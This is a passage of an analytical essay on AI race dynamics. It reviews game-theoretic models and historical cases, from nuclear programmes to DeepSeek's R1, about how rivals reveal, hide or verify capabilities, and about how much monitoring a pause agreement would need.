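Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China could deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can hold each other to pacing by threatening to return to racing, which would also endanger the firm that carries out the threat. Sabotage would instead slow the race, but it could start a war.

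This kind of deterrence requires progress to be visible. The threatening state must notice a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it, so a long lag between internal and visible capability weakens the threat in the same way it weakens pacing. The rival must also believe that the threatening state would notice.

Accuracy matters as much as speed. In the example above, a state that starts at 70 percent and cannot see its rival's progress attacks no matter what the rival does. The rival then gains nothing by holding back, and the threat may give it a reason to hurry. A threat of sabotage deters a state only if that state can expect to be left alone when it holds back, which requires that its rival can see it holding back.

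## What rivals reveal, exaggerate or hide

In most of the models so far, the modeller decides what each competitor knows. Real competitors choose whether to publish a result, stage a test, boast or keep quiet, and their rivals draw conclusions from the choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this choice out of their model and suggest it for later research.

### Does it pay to look strong?

A common argument is that a strong competitor should show its strength, because a rival that realizes it cannot win will give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the first American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, in 1952 and 1953, as displays meant to deter. By the same logic, a weak competitor should exaggerate its strength.

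The race models do not support this as they stand. Take the earlier example of two equally capable states with m = 4 and e = 0.9, and suppose one of them can make the other believe whatever it likes about its capability. The rival chooses the safety level that suits the gap it believes in, and the deceiver replies as well as it can:

| What the rival believes | Rival's safety | Deceiver's safety | Deceiver's payoff | Disaster |
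|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two are equal (the truth) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 44% |
| The deceiver is 1 ahead | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 57% |
| The deceiver is 1 behind | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 11% |

Bluffing strength backfires here. The rival thinks it will probably lose and has little left to protect, so it drops precautions and speeds up. Feigning weakness works very well, because the rival thinks it can take every precaution and still win, so it slows down. Even the deceived rival gets a higher payoff than it would under the truth, 0.39 instead of 0.31. At lower enmity, bluffing strength does help the deceiver. With e = 0.3 and m = 10, it raises the deceiver's payoff from 0.57 to 0.68, but feigning weakness raises it further, to 0.86.

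Displays of strength deter a rival only if that rival can do something the basic model rules out, such as leaving the race, cutting its budget or making a concession. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some states might stay out altogether in a model that let them choose their budgets. If rivals can leave, looking evenly matched is the worst option for a competitor, which wants to look either so strong that its rival quits or so weak that its rival relaxes.

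### What silence gives away

A competitor that stays silent about its capabilities may reveal that they are weak. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this idea, now called the unravelling argument. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone gains from looking strong, and anyone can prove its capability for free. If all stay silent, rivals assume the average, 0.5, so competitors above 0.5 gain by proving their capability. Silence then suggests an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too, and so on until only the weakest stay silent.

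The argument breaks down to varying degrees when its conditions aren't met. If proving a capability lowers a competitor's payoff by 0.1, on the same scale as the benefit of looking strong, competitors with capability below 0.2 keep quiet. If half of all competitors have no proof to show and rivals can't tell which half, anyone with capability below about 0.41 can keep quiet without revealing whether they have proof. Demonstrating a capability may also teach rivals how to copy it, or just show them that it is possible.

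The most serious failure comes when competitors want to look weak, as in the example above. A laboratory can prove that it has a powerful system by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it has nothing better, so a laboratory that stays silent could be strong or weak.

Withholding results can also reveal a project, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, because physicists there were keeping their results secret. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

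Other observers have misread silence. In the autumn of 1950, as United Nations troops prepared to enter North Korea, Washington judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, partly because it saw none of the obvious military preparations (Slantchev, *Feigning Weakness*). China then moved several hundred thousand soldiers into Korea, largely unseen. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes more generally how a state that is determined to fight may act like one that is not, in order to catch its opponent unprepared.

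### Arming in private

Political scientists have studied the same choices in ordinary arms races. Kydd, in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), models two states in a dispute where one doesn't know how well the other can bear the strain of military spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result by saying that weak-looking states arm in private. Arlt, who works through the model in detail, says instead that the state's income is hidden and its arms are visible.

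The state whose income is hidden first makes a demand. A trusting rival concedes, even to a poor state that is bluffing, while a sceptical rival refuses and both sides arm. A rich state then arms enough to get what it wanted, while a poor one arms only enough to keep what it has. For example, suppose the rival loses 0.2 if it concedes. If it refuses, it loses 0.3 against a rich state and nothing against a poor one. It should refuse if it thinks the other state is less than two-thirds likely to be rich.

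In Kydd's model, the arms race takes the place of disclosure because spending shows how much a state can afford, and the race never leads to war. Kydd concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most. That conclusion applies poorly to races for dangerous technology, where the race itself may cause the disaster.

If states can hide their arms as well, war becomes possible. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and invest in military capacity before they bargain. They find that states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

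In a simple game, one state can secretly spend 2 on arms, and its rival then offers it either 4 or 1 out of a prize of 10. An unarmed state accepts either offer. An armed state accepts 4 but refuses 1 and fights, which leaves it with 4, before subtracting the cost of arms, and its rival with 3. If the rival always offered 4, the state would not arm. If the state never armed, the rival would offer 1, and the state would then do better by arming. In equilibrium the state arms half the time, the rival makes the low offer two-thirds of the time, and a third of disputes end in war. The state's expected payoff is 2 and its rival's is 6. These are the same as if arming were visible, because the savings on arms exactly offset the losses from war, so neither side would gain from openness.

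*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) is more favourable to transparency. In its model, when rivals can see military investments, the threat of a preventive attack deters large ones, and peace holds. When they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rivals may attack without firm evidence that it has. A state that hasn't armed may then be attacked because it can't prove it. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein left some doubt about whether Iraq still had banned weapons, partly to deter Iran, and the doubt helped the American case for war.

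### Keeping a breakthrough secret

Firms that have made part of a discovery also choose whether to reveal it. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development takes 12 months on average with the old technology and 4 months with the new one, which takes 4.8 months on average to find. Both firms begin by looking for the new technology. If one of them sees that its rival has found it, switching to the old technology gives it a 25 percent chance of winning, compared with 23 percent if it keeps looking. If the rival hides its find, the firm keeps looking and has the lower chance of winning.

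The firm could also patent the new technology and sell its rival a licence. Both would then finish sooner and save running costs, but the prize would be no larger. With these figures, hiding the technology is worth more than licensing it once the prize exceeds about 7.7 times a firm's yearly running costs. This assumes that the rival keeps searching for the technology without knowing that the firm has it, and that a firm can keep using a technology it discovered and kept secret even if its rival later patents it. Kim and Poggi conclude that firms conceal their breakthroughs when the stakes are very high and the law gives strong protection to firms that use a technology secretly.

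The resulting delay is a loss in this model because the model leaves out the possibility of disaster. But the finding still gives a reason to doubt that AI developers will share interim results out of self-interest. The larger the prize a developer expects, the less a licence fee or a faster finish matters to it.

### Signals of restraint

A state may also want to reveal its intentions, because fear of them can start a race that neither side wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) analyse players who almost certainly prefer that nobody arms, with a small chance that one of them would arm regardless. That small chance leads the most nervous of the peaceful players to arm, which leads slightly calmer ones to arm too, until under some conditions everybody arms. They find that talking beforehand can prevent most of these races if the chance that a player would arm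 regardless is small enough.

Talk is worth less when one side expects to gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first. They divide the costly signals a state could send into four kinds, depending on when it pays:

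| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once, with money back if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party |

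The textbook examples, mobilising troops and maintaining a base, show willingness to fight. Patell and Guest instead apply the theory to showing unwillingness.

In their formal model, a state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its adversary does not. The state sends a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, the state gains a decisive advantage, which it can use to dominate the adversary or leave unused. Suppose an attack costs each side 3, domination costs the adversary 20, and an aggressive state values domination at 10. Without a signal, the adversary attacks if it thinks the state is more than 15 percent likely to be aggressive.

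Sunk costs cannot show that a state is restrained in this situation. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 3 to avoid the attack, and an aggressive one would accept up to 13 because it also gets to dominate afterwards. An aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Instalments fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work if breaking the pledge lowers a state's payoff by at least 10, because even an aggressive state would then keep it. The adversary still doesn't learn which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary pledges carry a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little leverage over a state that powerful. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which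 the people in charge, or their aims, may have changed by the time the state gains its advantage.

They find reducible costs more promising, at least in theory. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. But wealth from AI might make the loss trivial, and a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back.

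An adversary is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether the advantage will ever exist. In the example, an adversary that puts the chance of the advantage existing at one half attacks only if it thinks the state is more than 30 percent likely to be aggressive. However, a signal of restraint can remove this uncertainty. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might lead rivals to think such weapons are close. A state may therefore find it hard to reveal good intentions without also revealing, or seeming to reveal, its capabilities.

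### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for a race driven by ignorance of a rival. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but the fear was mistaken. The German army had given up on building a bomb for the war by 1942. Emery-Xu and colleagues say Einstein wrote of his regret to President Roosevelt, but his statement appeared in *Newsweek* in 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death.

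The events after the Allies learned the truth are harder to fit to the models. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project around the end of that year because its purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. By then it was fighting only Japan, which had no serious prospect of a bomb, and American leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

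Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Manhattan Project to show a race becoming more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb would work, and spending rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The timing fits their account of effort better than their account of safety, because their example of a neglected risk is the July 1945 test, when Germany had already dropped out of the race. Learning that Germany was far behind might have stopped the project in 1941, but by the end of 1944 it had money, staff and new purposes.

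### Boasts, satellites and a hidden arsenal

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four other cases into a table, according to whether capabilities were private or public and how far the laggard was behind. The entries give the risk that the laggard took:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the race for long-range missiles |
| Public information | High: the Space Race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

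The most detailed evidence comes from the missile race. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would feel too far behind to compete. Instead, the United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boast failed because nobody could check it, so the Americans behaved like a weak competitor in a race with private information.

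That explanation has a problem. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and in the model a competitor that is sure of a wide gap behaves the same way whether or not the gap is real. The boast should therefore have calmed the race if the Americans believed it, and given them less reason to hurry if they didn't. A partly believed boast might explain their reaction, but so might the wish to avoid Soviet threats, which the model leaves out.

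Nearly all of the American build-up also came after the discovery that the missile gap favoured the United States. The force grew from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Domestic politics played a part. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the supposed missile gap, and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got.

When the bluff collapsed, the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech in October 1961. A year later Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba, and historians commonly count the exposed weakness among his motives. The disclosure was true, but the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War followed it. A laggard that can still gamble behaves this way in the model by Stafford and colleagues, but not in the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

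Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, demonstrated Soviet capability beyond doubt. President Eisenhower, who had given little priority to an American satellite, then sped up the work. After an American launch failed in December, a rival Army team put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. That team had nearly had the means to do this in 1956 but lacked permission. The gap was therefore small, and news of it produced a sprint. The evidence that the sprint made the programme less safe is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

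The Sputnik and missile cases are also not independent. The Soviet long-range missile carried Sputnik into orbit, and the launch did more than any speech to make Khrushchev's boasts believable. The same event therefore supports two cells of the table, one for public information and one for private.

South Africa's programme ran from 1971 until about 1990 and produced six bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first of them thermonuclear, but all were simpler fission weapons. They argue that secrecy avoided a race, since rivals did not know that they had fallen behind. But the secret leaked as early as August 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. Pressure from Moscow and Western governments then made South Africa call off its test. It is also unclear in what sense the gap between rivals was small, because the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.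 South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up, which may be enough to explain why there was no race.

The South African government had also planned when to stop hiding its bombs. If it came under serious threat, it would first tell Western governments about them privately and then, if they did not help, announce or test one. A table with one fixed label for each case cannot show this planned change from secrecy to disclosure.

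The example in the fourth cell is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the visible gap between these states and the nuclear powers, but also mention the technology that members receive and the retaliation a cheater would risk. They cite Argentina and Brazil as states that could have built a bomb but would not risk a race. Both countries stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s and ran secret uranium enrichment plants. From 1987 their presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two governments set up joint inspections. The table would predict a sprint between close rivals that had become open to each other, but Argentina and Brazil reached an agreement.

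The four cases show that each mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each cell to illustrate a model they already had. They also judged the gap, what each side knew and the risk after the fact, and an analyst with a different theory could have classified South Africa's gap as large. An equally important problem is that nobody hears of races that never started because a laggard learned how far behind it was and gave up.

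Better tests need a record of what each side did not know at the time. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes one approach, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub's study of secret alliances. A government with a secret ally knows something about its strength that its opponent does not. Because such treaties often come to light later, researchers can identify what each side did not know without guessing at anyone's beliefs. Something similar might be possible for technology races once archives open.

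### DeepSeek's R1

The clearest case so far of an AI disclosure changing rivals' beliefs came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On many tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could run it, and a paper on how it trained the model. A month earlier, it had put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million.

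Many observers concluded that the American lead had nearly vanished and that the money behind it had been wasted. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, close to $600 billion. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring forward some releases, and it launched o3-mini on 31 January.

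At least on speed, this is roughly how competitors in the race models react to news of a narrow gap. Whether precautions suffered is less certain. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testers' time from months to days, and the newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. But OpenAI had several strong competitors by then, and the report did not single out DeepSeek.

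Later estimates made the gap look wider than it had in January. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's own paper had said. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated the company's spending on servers at more than $1 billion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had an interest as a competitor and a supporter of export controls, judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

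R1 was probably near the short end of that range, since it came four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. So the release did reveal a fairly close rival, and the market's error was mostly about cost. Anyone could run the model, and its performance matched DeepSeek's claims. But nobody outside DeepSeek could check how much computing power and research had gone into it, so observers relied on a figure that covered less than they assumed. OpenAI added to the confusion by not yet releasing o3, a stronger successor to o1 that it had announced in December. People were therefore comparing DeepSeek's newest model with one that OpenAI had already improved on.

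Models in which a laggard gains by hiding don't easily explain why DeepSeek chose to publish. It may have done so to attract users, investors and recruits. *Private Strength and Public Signals* (Boudreau and Roy, 2025) models an army that must reveal its strength to attract volunteers, although its enemy is watching too. An AI company that wants to hire the best researchers has the same problem, and a company that is behind may need them more.

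## What verification must deliver for a pause agreement to hold

In most of the race models, a competitor that learns something about its rival can only adjust its own speed or precautions. A party to a pause agreement can also promise in advance to keep pausing unless it discovers that the other side has cheated. If the other side thinks discovery is likely enough, it has less reason to cheat, so monitoring can sustain an agreement without ever detecting a violation.

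Each side in a pause agreement needs to know whether its rival is complying and, if it isn't, whether there is still time to respond. This matters more to the pause than knowing how capable the rival is.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring a pause would need. This gives a way to test proposals such as Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, both sides declare their computing power, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited data centres.

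### What it takes to deter a breakout

In Gan's model, a front-runner and a laggard agree to pause, and each then decides whether to keep its word or attempt a breakout, which is a secret advance during the pause. In the main example, both countries have the same payoffs:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| The country advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

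These figures assume that each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at a further 4, and expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances. A country that values its own victory at 5 and its rival's at 1 has an enmity of 0.8 on the scale of the earlier models.

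Without monitoring, a pause agreement is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, evidence of a breakout turns up at random, on average λ times a month. If any arrives within the response window w, the other country restarts its own programme in time, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

A country that breaks out gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. Keeping its word is at least as good if the chance of a timely finding is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent. That chance is 1 − exp(−λw), so the condition for deterrence is

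λ ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race)/(cooperation − race)].

In the example, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, the detection rate λ must be at least 0.032 per month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

Monitoring also has to be affordable. Each country pays a cost k for each unit of λ, and it will sign only if the agreement is still worth at least as much as the race after it has paid. This gives an upper limit:

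λ ≤ (cooperation − race)/k.

With k = 27, the limit is 1.5/27 = 0.056. Since 0.032 is below that limit, an agreement is possible. Each country would spend 0.86 on monitoring and keep 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

A system that caught 90 percent of breakouts in time would need λ = 0.19 and would cost each country 5.2, more than twice what cooperation is worth. Even the most expensive monitoring that both would accept catches only 49 percent. Governments may find it hard to accept a system that would miss 68 percent of breakouts, but negotiators who insist on near-certain detection may turn down an agreement that would have worked.

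A 32 percent chance of a timely finding is enough only if the assumed payoffs are right. If one country secretly valued control at 6 instead of 4, the chance would have to be 44 percent to deter it. Inspectors can't measure how badly a government wants to win, so a sensible treaty would include more monitoring than the formula requires.

### Mistrust raises the price

Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too.

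Gan writes that both countries prefer the least monitoring that works, because it is the cheapest. But at exactly that level, a country that is certain of its rival's good faith is only indifferent between complying and cheating, and the slightest doubt makes cheating better. The payoffs show how much confidence each level of monitoring requires at the start of the pause:

| Monitoring intensity λ | Chance of a timely finding | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | How likely the rival must be to comply |
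|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 32% | 1.64 | 100% |
| 0.040 | 38% | 1.42 | 64% |
| 0.050 | 45% | 1.15 | 43% |
| 0.056 | 49% | 1.00 | 36% |

Extra monitoring makes up for a lack of trust, but it uses up the gains from cooperating. In this example, two countries that each thought the other only 30 percent likely to comply could not agree on any level of monitoring.

The threat to restart must also be credible. After finding a breakout, the other country restarts because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and continuing to wait has a payoff of 0.6. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53 percent instead of 40, with the other figures unchanged, it would prefer to wait. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout.

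Gan finds this problem in the AI Futures Project scenario that supplies much of the model's calibration, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first, the front-runner would rather let a cheater go ahead than join such a race. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made racing safer, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's models, whereas in Gan's it gives countries more reason to want a pause but can make the threat that enforces it unbelievable.

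### Why the response window shrinks

The window for a laggard's breakout is the time it needs to catch up with the paused front-runner, minus the time the front-runner needs to restart. In the example, the laggard is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, which means learning from the front-runner's discoveries. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the laggard gets closer, and the laggard has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

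During a pause, both countries keep installing chips while their capabilities stay the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, the speed of a country's own research at a given capability doubles only once a year. A laggard that breaks out a year into the pause therefore starts with unchanged capability but does its own research twice as fast.

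| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (λ) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race. They prefer monitoring to racing only until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.9 months, but Plan A's pause lasts 60 months.

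A country that tested only its rival's AI systems would miss this change, because the gap between the systems stays the same. To know how much time it has, it must also know how many chips its rival has and how fast that number is growing. A treaty that froze the number of chips would keep that time from running out in this model, but both countries would lose the commercial value of the extra chips. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given and does not examine such a freeze.

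The date is sensitive to the assumptions. Each of these changes affects one input and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
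| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The example covers the pause only up to month 31.8, because a breakout begun after that could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends.

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In the example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring.

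### Near-equal rivals

A laggard can catch up faster when the rivals are more alike. One that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the front-runner, and learns nothing from the front-runner, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

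If the countries are equal in capability too, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, the agreement never works if a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress to gain, but it can last until month 12.4 if the lead takes 12 months. By month 12, research capacity has doubled, so a cheater can gain in about seven months what would have taken 12 at the start.

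This complicates the finding by Bova and colleagues that firms in close races have the most to gain from an agreement, because those firms may also be the least able to enforce one.

The last possible date also depends on how the two sides expect to divide control after a race. If the front-runner expects 55 percent instead of half, the laggard gains less from cooperating, and the date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the front-runner expects only 45 percent, the date moves to month 25.7. A front-runner might therefore extend a pause by accepting a more equal position than its lead would give it.

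The example gives little indication of how long a real pause could last. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and acknowledges that no evidence supports particular values for survival and control. The game covers a single round of decisions, in which findings are always true and a country that has broken out cannot turn back. Repeated rounds would probably make cooperation easier, and false alarms would make it harder.

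An even more important assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's calibration, a laggard that breaks out on the first day would overtake a front-runner that waited the full 36 months. But after restarting, the front-runner would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 39.6. If only building such AI first mattered, the laggard's breakout would fail even without monitoring. The shrinking window therefore matters mainly if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce its rival, before either side builds such AI.

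### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, such as money and staff. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the loss of security is usually a bigger drawback, because access that lets a rival check whether a state is arming may also reveal that state's weaknesses. They test this idea on three arms rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

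In one model, a state may arm and another may monitor it. An agreement holds only if monitoring is good enough to deter the first state from cheating but does not reveal so much that the second would rather use what it learns to attack than keep the agreement.

These requirements can conflict. Let openness be the chance that inspections reveal a breakout in time. With Gan's payoffs, it has to be at least 0.32. Suppose the inspecting country values keeping the agreement at 2.5 and attacking at 1.5 plus twice the openness. It will keep the agreement as long as openness is no more than 0.5, so any level between 0.32 and 0.5 works. If attacking is instead worth 1.5 plus four times the openness, the upper limit falls to 0.25, and no level of openness satisfies both countries.

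Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring had no effect on security, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could open itself to inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They therefore don't think the fear of secret cheating fully explains why arms control is rare, since states could remove the secrecy if it were safe to do so.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspecting his palaces would have revealed how to get past his security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. They argue that Iraq could not have proved it had suspended the programmes without endangering the regime. American officials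 mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also reject the common view that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had them, citing research that found no evidence for it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could monitor compliance. Aircraft and army vehicles came from factories that also served civilians, so limiting them would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed stocks of war material so low that France might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. Inspections can therefore endanger a country by exposing its weaknesses to allies as well as enemies.

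The superpowers found ways around the problem in a few cases. Satellites made inspections unnecessary for the first agreement on strategic arms in 1972. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty was more modest. American negotiators had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

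The Soviet Union also changed its mind about inspections in these years, after a new leader took power in 1985. Its political leaders had decided that inspections would embarrass the military more than weaken it. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, she now argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

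Large AI data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, so satellites could find most of them. But their chips, like aircraft factories, have more than one use. The same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful system, and the difference is invisible from outside. Inspectors who went in to check might see a company's methods or gain access to its models.

If losing secrets cost one country as much as the monitoring itself, its k would double to 54, and no agreement could begin in Gan's example. Leaks from the front-runner would also speed up diffusion and so shorten the response window. In a simplified version of Gan's model with a six-month lead and a 12-month window, a 10 percent increase in diffusion would shorten the window by about 0.6 months.

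A device that reports only whether a training run breaks the rules would avoid much of this, as the missile sensor did. The chip-based guarantees described earlier have a similar aim, and AI systems might one day act as inspectors that reveal only their verdict. A trusted third party could also see everything and report only on compliance. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side must trust the third party both to report violations and to keep out the other side's spies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt the second.

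### Trading knowledge for restraint

An agreement can also include sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain between a front-runner and a laggard. The laggard gives up its attempt to build a transformative AI system. In return, each time the front-runner makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

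Paying the laggard in money would not work as well as sharing knowledge. Once the front-runner was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the front-runner would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the front-runner paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the front-runner a reason to keep sharing.

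Whether the bargain is possible depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the front-runner doesn't fear it enough to share. This pattern holds when the stakes are high and ordinary AI research is profitable enough that a laggard would never stop on its own. When ordinary research is less profitable, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a bargain or gives up without one.

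Knowing the gap is therefore more useful here than in races without agreements, where a narrow gap mostly makes both sides less careful. A front-runner that overestimated its lead might refuse a bargain it needed. But a laggard too far behind could gain by exaggerating its progress, and Stafford and Trager's main model rules this out by assuming each side knows how advanced the other is.

Neither side needs to monitor the other's compliance perfectly. Stafford and Trager argue that a front-runner could hide a discovery only by giving up the profits from using it openly, and that a laggard could not restart a large programme without visible hiring and spending. A little cheating by the laggard might even help, because it would make the deal more attractive to join without threatening the front-runner much.

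They compare the bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also trades technology for restraint. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Alliances also explain some of this restraint, however, and critics think civilian aid has sometimes helped weapons programmes. The bargain reduces accidents because only one side is still developing the technology, but it does not slow the front-runner. The laggard has to accept that its rival will win, which becomes harder as enmity rises.

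### Disclosure with conditions attached

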